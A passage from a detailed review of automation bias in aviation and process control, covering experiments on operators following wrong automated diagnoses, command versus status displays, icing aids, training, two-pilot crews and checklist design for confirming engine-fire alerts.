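Skitka concluded that people follow wrong automated advice because they fail to look at other evidence, not because they discount it. The scenarios show that students who have all the facts give a computer's message no special authority, but they are weaker evidence about pilots, because nobody tells a pilot that the fire detector is right 80 per cent of the time and the gauges 90. The pilot has to estimate this from experience, and one who overrates the detector will discount the gauges while reasoning just as the students did.

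The conclusion also assumes that people who go wrong either discounted the evidence or didn't look at it. Ruling out discounting doesn't show that they didn't look, because they may have looked at a gauge and failed to take in what it showed.

### Readings that had to be opened

Psychologists in Berlin studied this with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid announces faults and identifies a cause, such as a leaking valve. The operator can check most of its diagnoses by opening two to four readings, such as tank levels and gas flows. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds, so the log shows which readings the operator opened before accepting a diagnosis.

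For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students on this task and warned them to check the aid's diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 11 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 23 students in the analysis, 74 per cent followed the wrong diagnosis, and about four-fifths of those had not opened all the readings they needed to check it.

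Students who missed the aid's mistake had checked fewer readings beforehand. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, they opened 49 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 89 per cent among students who later caught the mistake.

The overlooking explanation predicts this result, but the result does not support Skitka's further suggestion that omission and commission errors both come from poor vigilance. Watching for faults and checking a diagnosis seem to be separate habits. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis had monitored the system as much as the others while no alarm was showing, and had missed no more unannounced faults. Students who had seen the aid miss faults during training monitored the system more closely afterwards, but did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

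Manzey and colleagues tested 56 students on a revised version of the task, 42 with an aid and 14 without one. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 aided students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas only one of the 14 unaided students failed to identify the same fault. This time, most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed.

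The table compares these results with those of a second experiment by the same researchers. Bahner and colleagues reported percentages, so the split in their column is approximate.

| | Bahner and colleagues | Manzey and colleagues, 56 students | Manzey and colleagues, 88 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with an aid | 23 | 42 | 88 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| Had not opened every necessary reading | about 14 | 7 | 6 |
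| Had opened every necessary reading | about 3 | 11 | 5 |

About 19 of the 46 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had first called up all the evidence against it, so they didn't go wrong by failing to look.

The proportions may differ because the students in the 56-person experiment checked thoroughly, opening 93.5 per cent of the necessary readings while the aid was right. When people check this thoroughly, few of their errors can come from not checking, and the rest must have another cause.

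Even these students checked less when it took more effort. They completed 97.6 per cent of the steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, but 91.1 per cent when they also had to adjust the system and watch its response. Moving a thrust lever to check an engine is closer to the second task.

### Looking without noticing

The students who opened every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis may have understood the readings and dismissed them, or not taken them in. The log showed that students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, as one would expect if they had noticed a conflict. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than when the aid had been right, which suggests that they may not have taken the readings in.

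Someone who notices a contradiction and decides to trust the aid would presumably hesitate too. Manzey and colleagues therefore suspected that these students were carrying out the checks without taking in what they showed. The researchers compared this to inattentional blindness, in which a person looks straight at something and does not see it.

To test the idea, the researchers ran the experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis. The students then had to state what the aid had proposed, which readings they had checked and how the critical readings compared. Only 11 students had accepted the wrong diagnosis, partly because half of the 88 had already seen the aid make a mistake. Only two of those 44 accepted it.

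Of the 11 students who followed the aid's diagnosis, six had not checked everything. Four of the other five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have supported the diagnosis, although the flow on the screen had been much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

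Only one of the 11 errors was a clear case of discounting. With so few errors, the true share is very uncertain (the exact 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.2 to 41 per cent), but it is unlikely to be more than half.

The recall test has a weakness. As with the 1998 pilots, the three false memories of a normal flow may have formed after the decision, so those students could have noticed the low reading and discounted it. Stopping the simulation at once left less time for false memories to form, but did not rule them out. A student might also see a low figure but take it for normal because the aid has just suggested a fault in which the flow would be normal. Whether that student has overlooked the evidence or discounted it is partly a matter of definition.

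The experiment also gives some evidence on whether people check less as they get used to a reliable system. If they do, more of them should follow a wrong diagnosis after a long run of correct ones. Six of 44 students did so after five correct diagnoses, and five of 44 did so after 20. Manzey and colleagues caution that such habits develop over months or years at work, while a laboratory session has only a few hours to reproduce them.

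Students' trust in the aid changed without a matching change in how much they checked it. Those who saw the aid fail at the start rated it as less trustworthy, and their ratings slowly recovered as it continued to be right. But they kept opening 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for students who had seen no failure. Only asking operators how much they trust a system may therefore reveal little about how carefully they check it.

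Pilots also look at displays without taking them in. In a simulator eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), cited by Manzey and colleagues, some pilots looked at the indicator showing the automation's mode but still made errors about the mode. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, conclude more generally that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness of it. They add that a person may be aware of information without having looked directly at it. Eye-tracking data could therefore overstate or understate what a pilot knew.

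Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, propose a model in which skipped checks and inattentive ones are the same kind of problem. They argue that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. The model would explain why Skitka's students followed wrong instructions while tracking a target, but did not favour the computer when their only task was to read a scenario. The AutoCAMS students were also busy, since they had to record a carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a prompt that appeared about twice a minute.

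However, the model is so broad that it is hard to refute. It can attribute unopened readings and unnoticed ones to the same cause. The clearest counterexample would be a person who overrode the contrary evidence but could report it accurately, and a log of clicks or eye movements can't identify such a person.

Most of this evidence suggests a lapse of attention rather than discounting, which supports the view that automation discourages information gathering. But that view is incomplete, because people do not always take in the readings they open. A checklist that only requires a pilot to touch each item might have helped the six students who checked too little, but it would not have helped the four who looked at everything and could not report what they saw.

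### Stopping the simulator at the engine controls

To tell whether pilots overlook contrary readings or discount them, a checklist experiment with a false fire alert and normal engine readings would have to combine eye-tracking with the method Manzey and colleagues used. When someone reached for the engine controls, the researchers would stop the simulator and ask each pilot separately what the gauges had shown and how likely a fire was.

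A pilot who did not look at the temperature gauge and does not know the reading has overlooked it. One who looked at the gauge but reports a high temperature, or can't say what it showed, has probably not taken in the reading. A pilot who correctly reports a normal temperature and is still almost sure there is a fire has discounted the reading. The pilot's estimate of the chance of a fire matters because a pilot who puts it at only 15 per cent might still shut down the engine as a precaution. That would be a judgement about risk and would not show bias towards the automation.

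If pilots look equally often with paper and automatically sensed checklists but remember less with the automatic one, automation is making them less attentive, and a count of their glances would not show it. If the two groups look and remember equally well, but more crews with the automatic checklist reach for the wrong engine, the cause must be something other than reduced attention, such as greater trust in the alert.

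Each crew can take part only once, because pilots who expected the questions would look more carefully than usual. Researchers can learn why crews choose the wrong engine only from the crews that reach for it. If a quarter of crews do, the researchers would need about 80 crews to get 20 errors. Stopping the simulator also prevents the researchers from seeing what a crew would have done next, including whether it would have restarted the engine.

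## Whether commands mislead more than status information

A status display might show "Left engine fire", while a command display might show "Shut down left engine". If the left engine is healthy, both are wrong, but many human factors researchers expect the command to do more harm because it removes the step of deciding what to do. A pilot who reads the status display still has to make that decision, and may look at the engine's temperature while doing so.

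The more general claim is that wrong guidance does more harm the closer it comes to naming an action. Researchers often describe this using a scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. Manzey and colleagues explain that it divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying the response out. Automation has a higher "degree" if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. A light that signals an unspecified fault has a low degree, a message that names the fault has a higher one, and a system that shuts the engine down by itself has the highest.

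A status message works much like a command if the pilot knows only one response to it. Pilots learn a set response to an engine fire, and in the 1998 glass-cockpit study every pilot shut down the engine after a message that named no action. The type of display should therefore matter most when the same condition could require different responses.

### Where a checklist falls between the two

An electronic checklist gives both commands and status information. A line such as "Fuel valve … closed" is a command, and its colour shows the valve's status. The commands also depend on a diagnosis, because the crew should follow them only if the checklist fits the fault.

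A paper handbook contains the same commands as an electronic checklist, so moving a procedure to a screen doesn't make it any more of a command. It matters more whether the crew selects the procedure, as in the NASA study, or the system does, as on the Boeing 777. On the 777, a false fire message would come with instructions for shutting down a particular engine, although the crew would still have to open the checklist and carry it out.

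If commands do mislead more than status information, the risk in an electronic checklist comes mainly from its automatic link to the alert, and much less from how it tracks finished items. The claim that commands mislead more therefore gives little reason to expect the pattern of shutdowns in the NASA study.

### Ice on the wing or the tail

The best-known test of the claim concerns ice, which can stall an aircraft's wing or its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. After a wing stall, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. A tailplane stall usually requires pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps, so a pilot who confuses the two can make the problem worse.

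Pilots often have little information about ice on their aircraft. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, describe a survey of regional airline pilots in which 93 per cent of the 386 respondents detected ice mainly by looking for it. Pilots can't always see the tailplane, particularly at night.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested an aid for pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The simulator reproduced the shaking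 that each kind of ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so pilots could check the aid against what they felt. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time.

The table shows how often pilots stalled and how often they experienced an early buffet, the shaking that warns of a stall. It combines the results for the two displays.

| | No aid | Correct aid | Wrong aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 30.00% | 18.08% | 88.89% |
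| Early buffets | 20.56% | 7.87% | 73.61% |

A correct aid prevented some stalls, but a wrong one roughly tripled them. Manzey and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to commission errors, in which pilots followed the aid even though what they could feel contradicted it.

Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful on the command display, and in kinds of icing that pilots did not know well. But the status display can't have been safe either. The stall rate with a wrong aid fits 64 stalls in 72 encounters (four for each of the 18 pilots with an aid). Even if the command group stalled in all 36 of its encounters, the status group must have stalled in 28 of its 36, or 78 per cent. Most of the harm therefore came from the information being wrong, whichever display showed it.

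It is also unclear whether the command group saw the ice's location or only the recommended response. Bragg and colleagues, whose team included Sarter, write that the status display showed where the ice was and the command display showed how to respond. Manzey and colleagues describe the command display as showing both. If the pilots saw only the response, they may have done worse because they had no diagnosis to compare with the shaking, and adding one might have fixed the problem. If they saw both, the recommendation itself is the more likely cause.

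Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues are more favourable to commands. They suggest a command display for urgent problems such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and a status display if there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. This advice supports both kinds of display in the case that matters most here, an engine fire just after takeoff, because the fire is urgent and shutting down the wrong engine is very serious.

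### How often the aid can be wrong

Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it is wrong. If it is wrong with probability *p*, and the rates in the table hold, pilots with the aid stall as often as pilots without it when

18.08(1 − *p*) + 88.89*p* = 30.

This gives a *p* of about 17 per cent. The same calculation for early buffets gives about 19 per cent. The aid in the experiment was wrong 30 per cent of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts stalls in 39 per cent of encounters, which is more than without the aid.

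However, the table may understate how often unaided pilots stalled in ice. Their rates match 54 stalls and 37 early buffets in 180 approaches, which is the total for nine pilots flying 20 approaches each, including four without ice. No whole number of stalls or early buffets in the 144 approaches with ice gives either percentage. The rates for pilots with the aid match counts from the approaches with ice alone almost exactly (39 stalls in 216 would be 18.06 per cent, not 18.08). If the unaided pilots had no stalls or early buffets on the approaches without ice, their true rates in ice were 37.5 and 25.7 per cent, and the break-even point rises to about 27 per cent for both measures.

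On that reading, the aid was wrong in four of every 16 icing encounters (25 per cent), and pilots did about as well with it as without it. Although this count is reconstructed from percentages, it is a reason not to treat 17 per cent as a precise threshold.

The calculation also assumes that pilots rely on the aid in the same way however often it is wrong. That assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Suppose pilots follow correct advice in a share *c* of encounters and wrong advice in a share *w*, and otherwise fly as they would without an aid. If *B* is the reduction in stalls from following correct advice and *H* is the increase from following wrong advice, the aid breaks even when

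(1 − *p*)*cB* = *pwH*.

If pilots come to trust the aid less and both shares fall by half, the break-even point stays the same. It changes only if pilots get better or worse at telling good advice from bad. If they followed half as many wrong recommendations and just as many correct ones, it would rise from 17 to 29 per cent.

Experience could change this in either direction. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had already seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis less often than the others, but operators of a very reliable aid rarely see it fail. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that relying on an aid appropriately means adjusting trust as its performance varies or other information conflicts with it. A pilot can't easily do this with an aid that fails once in several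 years.

The break-even point hardly matters for a very reliable aid. If the icing aid were wrong 1 per cent of the time and every wrong recommendation caused a stall, pilots would still stall in only about 19 per cent of encounters.

The experimenters chose the 70 per cent figure, so nobody knew how reliable a real version would be. Bragg and colleagues tested a neural network for the system in simulated flights. Its estimate of icing severity was off by more than 1 per cent of the difference between a clean and a typically iced aircraft only 0.31 per cent of the time. But they attributed this accuracy largely to precise modelling of the forces on the control surfaces, which might not be available in practice. Estimating severity is also a different task from telling wing ice from tailplane ice, and confusing those two led the pilots to stall.

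### Showing the aid's confidence

A pilot who knows that an aid is right 70 per cent of the time still doesn't know whether its current advice is correct. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether more specific information would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with an icing aid. Half knew only its overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

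The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working. Commands did not turn out to be worse than status information in this study, so the earlier difference between the displays is not well established.

The reversals suggest that the confidence display helped pilots both decide whether to follow the advice at the start and reconsider that decision later. Pilots who know that the advice is uncertain have a reason to keep watching after they have acted on it. In an engine fire, they might reduce the engine's thrust and check the readings again before cutting off the fuel. A confidence display would be less useful once the crew had discharged the extinguisher.

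Both groups had an aid, so the experiment can't show whether an aid with a confidence display is better than no aid. The benefit of the display also depends on the aid showing less confidence when it is wrong. Suppose an aid is wrong in 20 of 100 encounters and shows low confidence in 30. If all 20 errors fall among those 30, a pilot can safely follow the other 70 recommendations. But if the errors are spread evenly, only six fall among the 30, and the display doesn't help the pilot identify them. The display could be similarly unhelpful when a fire detector is broken, since the system may have no sign that its input is false.

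### Routes, targets and arrows

Other experiments have varied how directly the guidance names an action. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy studied how people replanned flights around bad weather. One version of their computer tool let users sketch routes and see the consequences. Another found a route that met the user's constraints, and a third also proposed a route without being asked. When the proposed route was poor, people who received the proposal were more likely to adopt it than people who had to explore the options themselves.

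That result fits the claim and suggests that timing also matters. A recommendation that arrives before the user has looked at the weather can shape what the user looks for. It might do less harm if it arrived after the user had sketched a route. A checklist that opens at the same time as its alert poses the same risk as an early recommendation, because it gives the crew a procedure before they have examined the engine readings.

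In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had people decide which military unit should engage which target. Participants chose correctly 89 per cent of the time without help, but 70 per cent of the time when the automation gave wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues report that accuracy fell most when the automation recommended one specific decision.

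These figures limit how often the advice could be wrong and still be useful. Even if people always chose correctly when the advice was correct, their overall accuracy would fall below 89 per cent once the advice was wrong more than 37 per cent of the time (11/30). The limit would be lower if people sometimes chose wrongly despite correct advice.

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, asked 56 people to find one of 48 similar objects in a room. An augmented-reality headset showed them an arrow pointing to the target, a small map marking its position, or a picture of it. For half of the participants, 17 per cent of the cues were wrong. On those trials, a similar object stood in the target's place, and the correct response was to report that the target was missing.

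With the arrow, accuracy fell from 89 per cent when the cue was right to 13 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy with the map was almost as low when the cue was wrong. With the picture, accuracy fell from 80 to 43 per cent. The paper also gives 57 per cent for the picture, but that seems to be the error rate. An arrow is close to an instruction to pick an object, so the results appear to strongly support the claim that commands mislead more than status information.

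These results provide weaker support than they appear to, because the picture was never false. On the "wrong" trials, the arrow and the map pointed to the substitute, while the picture still showed the real target, so participants could compare the substitute with it. Participants using the arrow had to rely on their memory of the target. The experiment therefore compared a false cue with an accurate reminder. Each participant also had only two wrong trials with each type of cue.

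The map's poor result is harder to explain by the difference between status and command. A map only shows where something is, and the user must still turn and find it. Yet the map misled people about as much as the arrow did, perhaps because both singled out one object. How many options a display leaves open may matter more than whether it is phrased as an instruction.

A cue that does more harm when wrong can still be better overall. At the experiment's 17 per cent error rate, average accuracy works out from these figures to about 76 per cent with the arrow and 74 per cent with the picture. The picture becomes more accurate only if the arrow is wrong more than about 23 per cent of the time. People also found the target much faster with the arrow, but slower with the picture than with no cue.

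A more direct comparison by Manzey and colleagues did not support the claim. They divided 42 of the students in their spacecraft life-support task into three groups of 14, each with a different aid. One aid only gave a diagnosis, one also recommended actions, and one carried out the actions once the student agreed. The wrong diagnosis misled six students in the first group, seven in the second and five in the third.

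Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a sizeable difference. The task may also have kept the difference small, because a student who accepted the diagnosis could look up the matching repair. But for the faults that were hardest to verify, students whose aid would carry out the actions completed fewer of the necessary checks than the other students. They usually looked at the readings but did not adjust the system to see how it responded.

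An earlier experiment by Lorenz and others in 2002 used a similar task and found the opposite. People whose aid would act unless they vetoed it spent longer checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended actions. Manzey and colleagues point out that the veto came with a fixed waiting period, so those people may have checked more because they had the time. A designer could use this effect by having a checklist pause before an irreversible step.

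### The debate over degree of automation

The largest attempt to combine such results, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), analysed 18 experiments. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, it found that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but people know less about the situation and recover less well from failures. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The drawbacks were most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, which is roughly the difference between a status display and a command display.

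The pattern supports the claim, but evidence about automation failures in general is only indirect evidence about false commands, because automation can fail by stopping as well as by giving wrong advice. The students in the study by Manzey and colleagues experienced both kinds of failure. After the aids were removed, students whose aid had carried out the actions controlled the oxygen level slightly worse than they had at the start, while the others had improved. Yet the same group was no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. People may therefore lose practice with highly automated systems without becoming easier to mislead.

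In an exchange with Kaber, who was concerned that individual experiments gave inconsistent results, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the trade-off can predict performance in complex work at all. They argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should develop design principles from studies of the real setting. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the model and argues that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

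Jamieson and Skraaning's objection is somewhat persuasive for checklists. A person searching a room for a toy-brick object has one task and one cue, while an airline crew is two people with many instruments and a practised procedure. Any of these differences could weaken the effect of a false command, although practice could strengthen it if the response has become automatic. The icing experiments are the closest to flight-deck conditions, and their results conflict on whether commands mislead more than status information.

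The studies also share researchers, so their evidence is not fully independent. Wickens helped devise the scheme, carry out the meta-analysis and run the headset study, and Manzey worked on both the meta-analysis and the life-support experiments. The results may still be right, but a test by researchers who doubt the model would add more than another by its supporters.

### Testing commands in checklists

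An experiment on checklists would need to give every crew the same alert and vary only how directly the guidance prompts an action. All crews would see a fire message for the left engine. One group would find the checklist themselves, a second would have it open automatically, and a third would have it open automatically and also see the words "Shut down left engine". The fire would be real for half of the crews in each group. For the other half, the alert would be false, with normal readings for the left engine and a failing right engine.

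The real fires are necessary because a display could prevent wrong shutdowns merely by slowing every shutdown. If the claim is right, crews should make more wrong shutdowns and respond faster to real fires from the first group to the third.

Detecting a rise in wrong shutdowns from 50 to 75 per cent would take about 58 crews for each type of guidance, or 174 in all, plus those who face a real fire. The icing study needed fewer people because each pilot flew many approaches, so 27 pilots provided 540. Here, the aim is to measure how crews respond to their first false alert, and repeated ones would make them suspicious. Airlines already bring their crews to simulators for regular training, and adding one unexpected alert to those sessions could supply enough crews within a year or two.

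## Whether training, crews and design changes prevent the errors

In a second experiment for NASA, Skitka tested four ways to stop people following false alerts: telling them to check the alerts, teaching them about automation errors, putting a reminder on the screen, and giving them a partner. Only the teaching clearly reduced commission errors, and only in students who had just received it. In a parallel study with airline pilots, the teaching made no detectable difference.

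Changes to the checklist could do more, because a checklist can direct the crew to evidence independent of the alert. But the support for such changes is mostly specialists' judgement, and in at least one incident a condition printed on the checklist kept a crew from carrying out the right procedure.

### Teaching people about the errors

Skitka's 144 students did the same tracking and monitoring task as those in the first experiment, but over four flights instead of eight. Forty-eight worked alone and 96 in pairs. As before, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, and the students knew that the gauges and map were always right.

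Before the flights, one group learned that they could check the aid's instructions. A second group learned that they must check every one. A third group also learned that they must check, as well as how people come to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 | 1.61 |
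| Must check | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Must check, with explanation of the errors | 2.59 | 1.72 |

Students who heard the explanation made a third fewer commission errors than those with ordinary training, but they still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. None of the training affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same difference between the two types of error in the published article. The difference may arise because trained people can check a wrong instruction but get no cue to look for an event that the aid misses.

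The evidence for the explanation is weaker than Skitka's reported F of 12.80 suggests. A value that high would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but the averages and standard deviations in the table, with 32 individuals or pairs for each kind of training, give an F of only about 3.8 (p ≈ 0.03). F is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. The variation between groups is about 12.6, so the published figure may be that variation before the division. On the recalculated figures, the explanation did better than ordinary training, but its lead over the plain order to check could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.14).

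The students may also have guessed what the experiment was about. Someone who has just heard that people wrongly obey automated aids will expect some wrong instructions, unlike a pilot on a routine flight. The flights came straight after the training, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

Mosier and other colleagues ran the parallel study, *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), with 48 airline pilots in two-person crews. Neither the training nor a prompt to verify reduced the pilots' errors. However, the study had only 24 crews. If the researchers divided them evenly among the same three kinds of training, each kind had eight crews, and a study that small would miss a benefit as large as the students' about seven times in ten. The result is a reason not to rely on the training, but it doesn't show that the training is useless for pilots. Experience of an aid's failures,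 which seemed to help students in the life-support experiments, may work better than a briefing.

### Reminders and accountability

Half of Skitka's students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, but it made no difference to their errors. The word appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't help students decide which to doubt. A display of the aid's confidence, which helped pilots in an icing experiment, is more informative because it changes with the advice.

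Another approach is to hold people accountable for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 181 participants in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Those who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors.

This may show only that people try harder when they expect to explain themselves. Laboratory participants have little at stake, so their effort has plenty of room to rise. Airline pilots already answer for their mistakes, which could be why imposed accountability made no significant difference in the 1998 glass-cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues. If accountability specifically changes how people use automation, it should reduce automation errors more than it improves work on tasks without automation, whereas greater effort alone should improve performance on both.

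### Why a second pilot may not help

Skitka's pairs made about as many errors as students working alone. In each pair, the student acting as pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and map, but also had to solve 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

Two people checking independently should have done much better. Overall, the students followed 54 per cent of the wrong instructions. If each member of a pair independently had a 54 per cent chance of missing a given mistake, both would miss it 29 per cent of the time (0.54²), and the pairs would have made about 1.8 errors out of six instead of about 3.3. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, Skitka would almost certainly have detected a difference that large, but could have missed a benefit of half an error.

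The multiplication problems may explain some of this, but people also tend to work less hard in groups, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people who watched for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone. A pilot who knows a colleague is watching the gauges has less reason to watch them.

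Pilots can come to depend on a backup device in the same way, and this can weaken the safeguard it was meant to support. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) describes devices that warned pilots when they had missed a procedure or a checklist item. Airlines installed them as a backup, but after long reliable service they became the pilots' main source of warning. Billings cites the 1987 Detroit crash and a later one at Dallas as cases in which crews may have relied on a warning that did not come.

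Skitka points out that the airline pilots' study had no pilots flying alone. The study seems to confirm that a second person doesn't help, but any comparison with solo pilots has to use earlier studies. Skitka's own experiment let the pilot press a button without waiting for the co-pilot to agree, so it tested the presence of a second person, a weaker safeguard than a formal cross-check.

Even a diligent second pilot adds little protection against a false alarm when both pilots read the same display. Suppose a faulty detector produces the message "Left engine fire". The first pilot reads it, and the second confirms the word "left". This protects against misreading the message or reaching for the wrong lever. But both pilots would see the same message whether or not the engine was burning, so their agreement is no further evidence of a fire.

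The left engine's temperature gauge can provide further evidence of whether there is a fire if it has its own sensor. Suppose the crew think a fire is as likely as not, and the gauge reads high in 80 per cent of cases with a fire and 5 per cent of cases without one. A normal reading then lowers the probability of a fire from 50 to about 17 per cent, because the odds of a fire become 0.2 to 0.95. A normal reading on a second, equally accurate and independent instrument would lower it to about 4 per cent.

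If the threshold for a shutdown is again 9 per cent, the crew would need two normal readings to justify keeping the engine running. A checklist that had them check only one gauge could add a delay without changing what they should do.

Two pilots' opinions can also be less independent than they seem. The captain of Transair 810 accepted the first officer's statement that the left engine had failed, so the crew relied on one pilot's judgement.

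### Confirming the diagnosis before acting

The studies of training, reminders, accountability and partners all tested how people responded when automation conflicted with other evidence. The checklist design recommendations below come from regulators' guidance and rest mainly on expert judgement.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (2006), which covers paper checklists, cites shutting down the wrong engine as an example of an action based on a mistaken assessment. It tells crews that the monitoring pilot must positively confirm a critical step, such as an engine shutdown, before anyone carries it out. It also recommends printing these steps so that they stand out.

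This is a stronger safeguard than Skitka's pairs had, because the first pilot has to wait. But the instruction doesn't specify what the second pilot should look at. A pilot who confirms only that a colleague's hand is on the lever named in the checklist will not catch a wrong diagnosis. The rule also works only if crews follow it, and the pilot flying TransAsia 235 did not wait for a cross-check.

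The same guidance recommends putting a picture of the alert at the start of each emergency checklist, but a false alert also matches the picture. The guidance adds that where an alert could also be a symptom of a different fault, the checklist may need a note explaining this. Such a note comes closer to independent confirmation than the picture does.

The checklist could go further and require a full confirmation step before the item that cuts off fuel to the left engine. One pilot would read out that engine's temperature and one other indication of fire. If either was abnormal, the crew would continue. If both were normal, the checklist would have them check the right engine's readings before doing anything irreversible.

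The UK Civil Aviation Authority's advice on wording electronic checklists would suit such a step. It recommends objective yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pressure is above a stated figure. When pilots must rely on their senses, it prefers a comparison ("is there more smoke than before?") to an absolute judgement ("is there a lot of smoke?"). Asking for the actual reading would probably be better still, since a pilot can say "yes" or "checked" out of habit.

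Every added step takes time. The UK Civil Aviation Authority wanted as few actions as possible in emergencies where time or fuel is short, and preferred fewer than four memory items on any checklist. Two extra readings would take up much of that allowance.

A confirmation step can also make a crew reject the right procedure. The same guidance describes a crew who found the engine stall checklist after a series of engine surges. They took no action because, according to the checklist, a stall warning would appear on the display. The full procedure would have resolved the problem, but the airline's handbook had left out explanatory notes from the manufacturer's version. The crew decided to make an emergency landing at Birmingham.

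This crew compared the checklist with the evidence, found a mismatch, and held back, as many researchers would like pilots to do. A useful confirmation step therefore has to tell the crew what to do when the evidence disagrees with the checklist, and its designers have to know which signs can be absent during a real fault.

### Branches for similar faults

When several faults look alike, an electronic checklist can help the crew tell them apart. The UK Civil Aviation Authority suggested a system in which the pilot enters a keyword and then answers yes-or-no questions that lead to the right checklist. Such questions could catch the low oil pressure mistake that Burian describes.

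Designers then have to decide whether to hide or shade the branch that the crew did not choose. Hiding it keeps the screen clear but makes it harder to recover from a wrong answer, while shading it keeps the alternative visible but adds clutter. Shading seems better for misdiagnosed faults, since two of the pilots in Au's study noticed their mistake because of irrelevant steps.

The same guidance proposes that a system without sensors could prompt the crew to enter which engine had failed and then name that engine in every later step. This would prevent a mix-up halfway through the procedure, but if the crew entered the wrong engine at the start, every later step would name the wrong engine. A system with sensors could compare the crew's entry with the engine data and show any mismatch before the first irreversible step.

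Designers could also add a short delay between checklist items to keep pilots from rushing. The guidance mentions this option but urges caution, because even a brief wait can seem long under stress. This is a reason to reserve delays for irreversible steps.

Nicholls and Leathley found that two of their principles often conflicted. Showing crews only what they need reduces workload, but keeping them aware of the situation requires showing them the options, because designers can't foresee every circumstance. They left manufacturers and airlines to decide the balance. The UK Civil Aviation Authority withdrew its guidance on both paper and electronic checklists in November 2026.

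Regulators also try to reduce the number of false alerts. In 2010 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote section 25.1322, its standard for alerts on large airliners. The standard now requires alerts to give the crew the information to identify a fault and decide what to do, and designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has a closely matching standard. Fewer false alerts should mean fewer conflicts between cues. But as false alerts become rarer, pilots have less reason to expect one, and the standard does not require crews to confirm an alert with a second instrument.

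Normal testing could miss the problem too. The UK Civil Aviation Authority told manufacturers to try new emergency checklists in a simulator, record the time taken and any errors, question the crews, and repeat the trials until the results were acceptable. The instructions include realistic faults and a range of conditions, but don't mention false alerts. An engine-fire checklist could therefore pass because every crew shut down the burning engine, even if they would also have shut down a healthy engine after a false alert.

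### A trial of independent confirmation

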